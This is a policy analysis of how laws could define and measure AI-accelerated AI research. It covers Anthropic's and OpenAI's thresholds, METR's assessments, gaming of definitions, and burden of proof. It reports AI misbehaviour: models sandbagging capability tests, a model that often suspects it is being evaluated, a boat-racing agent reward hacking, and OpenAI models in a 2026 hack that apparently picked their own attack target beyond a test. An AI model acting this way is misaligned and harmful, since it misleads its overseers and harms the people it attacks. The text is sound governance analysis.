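Over 13 months, Anthropic's progress was only about a quarter faster than the baseline. The company had gained just 7 points in the nine months before Opus 4.5, so part of the later jump may have been catching up. Anthropic's own fits gave a slope of 1.86 or 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on whether the faster period started with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A law with a threshold of 2 therefore has to specify the length of the period, or each party will choose the length that suits it.

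Anthropic still found that its threshold, which it then described as compressing two years of progress into one, had not been crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that the gains exceeded the previous trend but attributes them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders who have the scores can repeat the division but cannot check the explanation without access to the company's internal data.

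The formula is also backward-looking. Anthropic achieved the gain before the finished Mythos Preview could help with research, so the ratio reflects at most the help from earlier models. Anterola and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a minimum that every company could agree to.

### Whether five times for three months equals twice for a year

To reconcile the companies' thresholds, Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI's factor of 5, sustained for three months, is equivalent to Anthropic's factor of 2, sustained for a year. They count only progress beyond the normal trend:

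- At 5 times normal speed, three months bring 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than normal.
- At 2 times normal speed, 12 months bring 24 months of progress, which is also 12 more than normal.

The arithmetic is correct under their definition, but the totals differ. The faster company makes 15 months of progress in three months, while the other makes 24 months of progress in a year. They would end the year level only if the faster company returned to normal speed for the remaining nine months. If it continued at 5 times normal speed, it would make 60 months of progress in the year.

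The equivalence also requires "several months" in OpenAI's text to mean three months, not six. It further assumes that progress in 2024, OpenAI's baseline, was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024, which was Anthropic's baseline until April 2026.

The two thresholds don't apply to the same companies, even when the extra progress is equal. A company whose research runs at 3 times normal speed for two years gets 48 months ahead of the trend without reaching 5 times. A legislature that cares about accumulated progress could limit how many months a company gets ahead of its trend, which would cover both a short burst and a long, moderate acceleration.

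### What else raises the curve

An index can rise faster because a company bought more computing power, hired more people, found a better technique or got more help from AI. The index alone doesn't show which of these caused the change.

Credit for faster progress can't always be divided between AI and other causes, even with perfect records. In the simple model above, the speed at which methods improve is the square root of the product of labor and computing power for experiments. Suppose AI makes labor 4 times as productive while the company also buys 4 times as much computing power for experiments. The speed then rises from 1 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 3. Without the AI, the speed would have been 2, so AI seems to account for 2 of the 3 units gained. Without the new computers, the speed would also have been 2, so they seem to account for 2 units as well. The two contributions add up to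 4, which is more than the whole gain.

The draft definition therefore needs a specific question to test whether a doubling is "largely because of AI". One that works is "Would the rate have doubled if the company had not used AI in its research?" In this example, the answer for methods is yes, because the new computers alone would have doubled the rate. If computing power for experiments had stayed the same, the answer would be no.

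Records of inputs can rule out some causes of faster AI progress. If training compute grew at its usual pace, it can't explain the speedup. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a break in the trend of training or experimental compute, and checking whether progress on benchmarks of AI research has sped up too. They also suggest that identifying the cause may be unnecessary, since faster progress may deserve stronger safeguards whatever caused it. I think they are right about duties that protect against misuse, because a model that can help make a weapon is no safer if its abilities came from more compute. But the cause matters for duties meant to keep people in control of the research.

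### What the companies found in 2026

Anthropic's public assessments changed quickly. After the February report and the April finding on Mythos Preview, the company acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but denied that the speed had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators.

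METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. "Less than 2" is a poor summary of a central estimate this close to the threshold.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, a small METR team worked inside the company, with a combined workload of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

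| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| AECI slope since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, very uncertain |

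These figures rule out a factor of 5, but the interval includes 2, so they don't show whether Anthropic has passed that factor. The lower result for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is up from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the rise to the addition of recent internal models.

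Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025. But METR also thinks other factors probably contributed. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

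Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The published averages make that less certain. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. The actual rate is only 1.6 times that, and Anthropic's policy requires double both the rate it would expect without AI and its fastest earlier rate. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet the first requirement. The gap would be smaller if progress would have slowed without AI. When Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month, it relied on what it expected from future models, so it didn't have to settle this question.

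Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so the public can see the slope of the trend but little of the evidence about its cause.

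Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

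The difference between the two companies may be real, but they used different indexes and baselines, and outsiders with deep access examined only Anthropic's data. OpenAI's task figures measure what its agents can finish, not how fast its models improve, so they don't settle the question for OpenAI either. A regulator comparing the three companies would need the same measurements from each.

### What a law could require companies to report

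Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They intend companies to use them in combination, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The table sorts eleven of them by the question they would help a regulator answer:

| Question | Metrics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Research benchmarks (#1); trials comparing people and AI (#2) | Benchmarks saturate, and trials are costly |
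| How much does it do in practice? | Staff surveys (#6); how researchers spend their time (#8) | People misjudge their own speed |
| What else changed? | Research headcount (#11); how the company divides its computing power (#12); capital's share of research spending (#13) | A company can buy computers for reasons unrelated to automation |
| Are people still in control? | AI use in high-stakes decisions (#7); later reviews of how well oversight worked (#9); incidents of AI subversion (#10); lists of what AI systems have permission to do (#14) | A company may miss the errors and incidents it most needs to count |

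The capital share is an example of a metric that has to be read alongside others. If a laboratory spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on computing, its capital share is 70%. If computing rises to $1.7 billion while the payroll stays the same, the share rises to 85%. The increase may mean that AI agents are doing work the laboratory would otherwise have hired people for, or just that it is training a larger model. A breakdown of computing power by use would show which. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and spending of that kind should be recorded separately from spending on training runs.

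A law could start with the metrics that are relatively easy to collect. According to Chan and colleagues, these include headcount, the division of computing power, capital share, permission lists and AI use in high-stakes decisions. Controlled trials and reviews of past oversight take much more work, so a law might require them once a year, or only after a large change in the easier metrics.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of computing power and capital share. Voluntary access has limits. According to Bot Mutiny, midway through METR's assessment and before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power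 between capabilities and safety.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents run ten times as many experiments with the same number of reviewers, this gap can grow even when the capability index rises at its old pace, so a law based only on acceleration would miss it.

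For part (b) of the draft definition, the minimum is a record of each model's score and of the inputs that might explain it:

> Every three months, a developer must report, for each of its most capable models, released or not, the model's score on a specified capability index and the date its training ended. The developer must also report the computing power it used for training, for experiments and for running AI in its research, and how many research staff it has.

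Reporting the date training ended prevents a late release from making progress look slower. Reporting computing power separately lets a regulator test the explanation that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 4 Argon. After a few years of such reports, the regulator could also calculate each company's baseline from the same index over the same period, instead of choosing two old models from a chart.

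## How definitions are gamed and how drafters respond

A developer loses little by reporting a capability score honestly when nothing depends on it. But if a high score brings inspectors or halts a project, the developer benefits from a lower score, even if the model is just as dangerous.

Definitions that rely on a capability score usually run into Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while at the Bank of England. The score tracks danger reasonably well while developers are only trying to build better models, because the same work raises both. Once a legal duty depends on the score, developers have a reason to lower it without reducing the danger.

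*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why rules for new technologies fail, warns that officials too may lose sight of the danger and treat control of a proxy as an end in itself. The article takes its central idea from a boat-racing game in which OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for points instead of its place in the race. The agent never finished because it scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it did so.

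A company bound by a definition can change the product, the test conditions, the timing or the definition itself:

| What the company changes | Example | Main drafting response |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just under US export limits | An anti-avoidance clause |
| The test conditions | Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected a test | Required elicitation effort and hidden test tasks |
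| The timing | A later release date lowers a measured rate of progress | Tests on fixed dates |
| The definition | A safety framework lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | A duty to report changes, and a common minimum |

### Changing the product

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. For Chinese customers the company made the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It also made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

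The drafters had joined the two limits with "and", so Nvidia only had to lower one number. A year later the department issued a rule that covered both new chips. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the department waived the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory, which helps in running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a license for that chip as well.

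Quick amendments work only if officials notice the new product and have the power to act. Courts won't necessarily fill the gap. A 1992 US law required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but it followed the plain words and held that the law didn't cover the player.

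An anti-avoidance clause lets officials act against a company that stays under a numerical limit but defeats the limit's purpose. Tax law has the most experience with such clauses, because companies routinely arrange their affairs to stay just within the rules. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* guesses that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of what tax law was meant to stop, and expects AI companies to treat compute limits the same way. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 lets the tax authority cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement if gaining it was one of the arrangement's main purposes and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action.

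An AI version needs one more condition, because legislators often want companies to stay under a threshold. A developer that builds a weaker model to avoid the duties has done what the law intended. The clause should apply only when the number falls and the danger doesn't:

> A model counts as above a threshold if its developer chose the model's design or training mainly to keep a measured value below that threshold, and the choice did not substantially reduce the danger the threshold addresses.

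The clause makes the law much less clear. A judge applying it has to decide what the developer intended and how dangerous the model is, the questions the numerical threshold was meant to avoid. A company that stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations because its money ran out can't be certain that a regulator will believe it. Advance rulings would help, since a developer could describe its plan and get a binding answer before training. The clause suits civil duties much better than crimes, for the reasons courts gave in the vagueness cases.

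A milder remedy is to state the law's purpose in its text. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that if a statute tells judges to read every provision in light of its purpose, even judges who normally keep to the literal text have to do so. It concedes that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. A purpose clause mainly helps judges interpret ambiguous words and would do little where the law sets a figure such as 10^26.

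### Changing the test conditions

Volkswagen met the legal emissions limit in official tests by making its diesel cars run cleaner when they were being tested. Software in the cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognize a laboratory test, then turned up the exhaust cleaning. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the scheme by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving on ordinary roads. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law.

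US rules already banned "defeat devices", so the agency didn't have to invent a new offense. A defeat device is a part or software that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless the official test substantially includes those conditions or the device protects the vehicle from damage. The definition compares the test with normal use, so officials don't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat.

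The exception for protecting the vehicle shows the drawback of such a definition. European law has a similar exception, and carmakers used it to justify software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cool or hot weather. The EU's Court of Justice didn't rule until 2022 that the exception can't cover a device that would operate for most of the year in normal driving.

The same gap between test and use can arise with AI models even when no one intends to deceive. Anthropic's 2024 review found that basic techniques were missing from some tests, including keeping the best of several attempts and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The company had disclosed the omissions in an internal report, thought they were unlikely to have hidden much capability, and began to track them systematically.

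Letting a model reason before it answers and giving it several attempts can determine whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is success on 50% of a set of tasks, and a model succeeds on 15% of attempts when it answers at once and 25% when it reasons first. If it reasons first and gets four independent attempts at each task, and a program can recognize a correct result, it succeeds on 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%, of the tasks. A tester who used neither technique would report 15%, possibly in good faith.

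A drafter can specify how hard testers must try to elicit a capability, either by listing techniques and a minimum budget or by describing the result they must achieve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes the second approach. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the model), testers should also consider training it further, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. Even then, OpenAI regards a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

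A list is easy to check but soon goes out of date, while "everything an adversary could extract" has no obvious end. The two work better together:

> The developer must use the listed techniques and any other technique that a well-resourced user could apply to the model. It must report results at three or more compute budgets. It must not conclude that a model is below a threshold if the results were still clearly improving at the highest budget.

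The last sentence lets outsiders judge effort partly by inspecting a curve. People would still argue about what counts as "well-resourced" and "clearly improving".

A developer that knows the test tasks can train its model to do badly on them, or leave out tools the model needs for them. To prevent this, an outside body could write new tasks and keep them secret until the test. But a company can't check its own compliance against a test it has never seen, and a court might ask whether the company had fair notice. The regulator should therefore publish the kinds of task, the scoring method and some retired examples, and keep only the current tasks secret. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's logs will contain the tasks after the first test, so the regulator has to keep paying for new tasks and showing that they are as hard as the old ones.

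### When the model may be holding back

A model can also underperform on tests without its developer telling it to. OpenAI describes sandbagging as an ability and tendency to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. A ban on developers installing defeat devices would not cover this, because the developer may have installed nothing and may be misled too.

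A model can sandbag to avoid a restriction only if it suspects it is being tested, and recent models often do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, so the figure doesn't show how often the model suspects a test of its abilities. The model also may not have held anything back when it suspected a test.

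A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a rule-out, a documented finding that the model has not reached a threshold. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 500 times out of 500. If it was trying each time, and the attempts were independent, a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 0.6%. But if the model voiced suspicion in 96% of the attempts, only 20 remain in which it gave no sign of suspecting a test. From 20 failures in 20 attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. Even that limit may be too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

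Success on a capability test is much harder to fake than failure. If a model completes the task, it has the ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Drafters can therefore accept a positive result without further evidence but require extra evidence for a negative one, such as a comparison with the model's performance in ordinary work.

OpenAI's framework suggests responding to sandbagging either with an elicitation method that overcomes it or with a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. An upper bound allows the duty to be applied even when no elicitation method is reliable, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement, and careful evaluators may disagree about it. If a model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%, one evaluator may add 10 points for possible sandbagging and another may add 25, and only the second will find that the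 model has crossed the threshold.

### Changing the timing

A threshold based on the rate of progress depends on release dates as well as scores. Mythos Preview's 16-point gain came 134 days after Opus 4.5, which made Anthropic's rate of progress 2.66 times its baseline. If the company had released the same model 45 days later, the ratio would have been 1.99, just under a threshold of 2. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its date with this in mind, but under a binding law every developer would know that a later release lowers the ratio.

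A company that delays a release loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research. The delay also shortens the gap before the next release, so the measured rate will jump later unless that release is also delayed. The company therefore gains time by delaying, and a few months may be enough in such a fast-moving field.

The draft reporting duty in the last chapter uses the date training ended, which removes the benefit of holding back a finished model. But developers often keep adjusting a model for weeks, and a developer that wanted a later date could train the model a little more. Testing the strongest model inside the company on fixed dates, whether or not it is finished, would prevent this. The law would then have to specify which of many partly trained versions is "the strongest", and developers would have to test unfinished models they might never use.

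Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, explaining that it had used the time to improve elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but a longer interval gives a model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

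A safety margin can cover the gap between tests. If a developer acts when a model is still some way below the dangerous level, the next model shouldn't pass that level before the next test. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In the 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Developers are likely to dispute the size of any margin a drafter adds.

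### Changing the definition

A company that writes its own safety framework can also amend it. Some amendments correct real mistakes, but an outsider may be unable to tell them from ones made for convenience. Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category before a threshold was set. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but under that policy no test result commits it to stronger safeguards.

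Some frameworks contain a way to relax the company's duties without any amendment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a company's model adds to what already exists. It applies if another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

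- assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less once a comparable model without safeguards is available. A person planning an attack will use the model without safeguards, while the careful company's honest customers put up with refusals and the company loses business. OpenAI adds the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

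The conditions may slow such a race without stopping it. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI and a second company both score 8, and a careless third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. If both careful companies have the same clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, so the least careful company would have largely set the level for everyone. The condition on overall risk should prevent a large drop. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and each relaxation appears to add less risk as the number of unguarded models grows.

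Under a less prominent passage of the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't repeat the three conditions, so the group could accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival's conduct, and OpenAI might not regard this as an adjustment it has to acknowledge.

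A large developer that used a competitor clause would also satisfy SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework, provided the clause's conditions were met. Anterola and colleagues favor a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which companies may exceed but not go below. A minimum removes the main reason for competitor clauses, at least among the companies it binds. But someone has to define "comparable safeguards" precisely enough to compare two companies, and safeguards are no easier to measure than capabilities.

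For other changes, the most useful duty is disclosure. SB 53 already requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't require the developer to show what difference the change makes. A stronger duty would be:

> Before relying on a changed threshold, test or scoring method, a developer must publish the change and report its most capable model's results under both the old and new versions.

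Under this duty, everyone can see when a model fails the new test but passed the old one. The duty would also have shown the effect of honest improvements, such as METR's new task set, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Its weakness is that "changed" is too broad. Testers fix bugs and update software every week, and if each fix counts, the important changes are hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. An exemption for minor changes would solve that problem, but the developer would decide which changes are minor.

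### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading companies began to argue about whether one measure could serve as a shared limit, and the argument was largely about gaming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) presented OpenAI's internal perplexity scores alongside the proposal for limits on pretraining loss, which is the same measure on a different scale. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in a call for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step up. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Of the five parts of a definition, the proposal supplied a thing to measure and a test.

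A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

> loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
>
> perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss and perplexity.

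The measure appeals to drafters because it is available before training ends and, unlike a compute threshold, reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that it has also held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Two companies' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 50. If one company's system splits the passage into 25 tokens, the loss per token is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4. If the other's splits it into 20, the loss per token is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity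 as a pacing proposal* that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

The first objection in Kaplan's reply of December 4 was that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures behind it:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
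| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have let through most of the progress made in that period.

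Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily worsen a model's score by adjusting how it trains the model, without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model could do without the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but would find it much harder to decide whether a company is gaming the measure when it trains its model to predict several tokens at a time or splits text in an unusual way, since each change may have a good technical reason. Auditors could read the training code and data, and try to bring out hidden ability with some extra training, but they would still need a definition of gaming.

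The third objection, that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, is partly about safety. Kaplan thinks this training is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

It is uncertain how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35 to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts the result would necessarily carry over, especially once companies had no other way to improve. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would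 keep discovering better methods while the cap was in force, so capabilities could jump suddenly if it were lifted. They still think a cap would be better than nothing, if a reasonable outsider judged compliance.

The two companies' positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The remaining question is how to combine these four indicators, and the choice between "and" and "or" matters as much here as it did for Nvidia's chips. If a duty applies only when all four indicators pass their limits, a developer can avoid it by keeping just one from passing its limit. If any one is enough, false alarms become more likely. With four independent indicators that each have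 a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

Requiring any two of the four indicators cuts that chance to about 1.4%, and a developer would have to suppress three of them to escape the rule. These figures assume the indicators are independent, but all four describe the same company's models, so the true figures would differ. The rule also makes it harder for developers to predict their position, because they have to forecast four numbers and how they might move together.

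## Who decides that a threshold is crossed, and on what proof

Even with a carefully worded threshold, the evidence will sometimes leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, the maker of a new drug must prove that it is safe before selling it, so a drug stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. Under a 1994 law on dietary supplements, the government must prove that a product is unsafe, so a supplement can stay on sale despite similar doubt. Officials first proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997, but didn't ban it until 2004, after many reports of deaths.

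### Three standards of proof

If a duty applies only to a model "shown to have the capability", the developer gets the benefit of the doubt, and a model that nobody has tested counts as below the threshold. OpenAI relied on a similar standard in February 2026. As Nolan reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), outside experts accused the company of skipping safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. If the framework had required OpenAI to rule out long-range autonomy, the company would have needed evidence that the model lacked it.

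If the duty applies whenever the developer "cannot rule out" the capability, doubt counts against the developer. Read literally, this standard covers every strong model, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model could never succeed. A drafter therefore has to specify how much doubt triggers the duty, for example by requiring that, after using a list of elicitation techniques, the tester is 95% confident that the model lacks the capability.

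Under a standard that requires "a strong argument that it is safe", a model can have a dangerous capability and still pass, because the argument can rely on safeguards. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry in its policy, but concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. A weak argument can also have a correct conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found the argument about automated research inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. A law that required a strong argument would have penalized Anthropic for its reasoning, even though METR agreed that the risk was very low.

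### An estimate on both sides of the line

Suppose a duty applies to models with a 50% time horizon above 12 hours. An evaluator estimates one model's horizon at 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is typical when few test tasks are long enough. The law could compare any of these three numbers with 12:

| Number that must exceed 12 hours | Result | Error it makes more likely |
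|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 8.5 hours | Not crossed | Missing a model that is above the line |
| Point estimate, 16 hours | Crossed | Either error, about equally |
| Upper bound, 55 hours | Crossed | Burdening a model that is below the line |

The lower-bound test is the only one that gives the right answer if the true horizon is 10 hours, and the only one that gives the wrong answer if it is 20 hours.

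Choosing a test means deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The lower-bound test applies the duty only when the evaluator is about 97.5% sure that the model is above the line, which makes sense if a false alarm is about 39 times as bad as a miss (97.5 / 2.5). The upper-bound test applies the duty once there is about a 2.5% chance that the model is above the line, which makes sense if a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The point estimate makes sense if the two errors are equally bad.

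On a rough calculation, there is an 80% chance that this model's true horizon exceeds 12 hours. An American civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so it would find that the model had crossed the threshold. A criminal court requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and an 80% chance is not enough. The same definition would therefore lead to opposite results in a civil law and a criminal one.

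The lower-bound test also gives developers a reason to test less. Suppose another model has an estimated horizon of 30 hours and a lower bound of 16, so it is over the line. If the developer uses a quarter as many tasks, the interval becomes about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. The lower bound falls to about 8.5 hours, and the duty no longer applies. Under the upper-bound test, the developer benefits from running more tasks, because a narrower interval may bring the upper bound below the line.

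The three tests can also disagree in another way. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is simply 2, Anthropic has crossed it only under the upper-bound test. This helps explain why Anthropic and METR disagreed about the company's August risk report. They disagreed less about the evidence than about how much evidence is needed to find that a threshold has been crossed.

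A drafter can set different tests for different duties, using the upper bound for less burdensome precautions, such as further testing, and the lower bound for severe penalties.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 started a dispute over whether the OpenAI models involved had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. That finding would have required a halt to further development. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal.

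Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" supported this, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and tried several methods of attack. But he saw how OpenAI could disagree. "Of all severity levels" might mean that a model has to exploit even the most severe kinds of flaw, and it was unclear whether these models had done so.

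That objection applies only to the first condition, since the second doesn't mention severity. It is unclear whether the second covers this case, because OpenAI had asked the models to pass a test and hadn't told them to attack a company. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the condition covers only attacks that a user asks for. A critic could reply that a model choosing its own target needs even less direction than the condition allows.

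OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised that a technical report would follow a review with outside advisers. Under the framework, nobody outside the company could demand more. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

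According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company found on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the July incident, was Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, remained at the lower High level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that the finding was preliminary and did not classify Astra as Critical.

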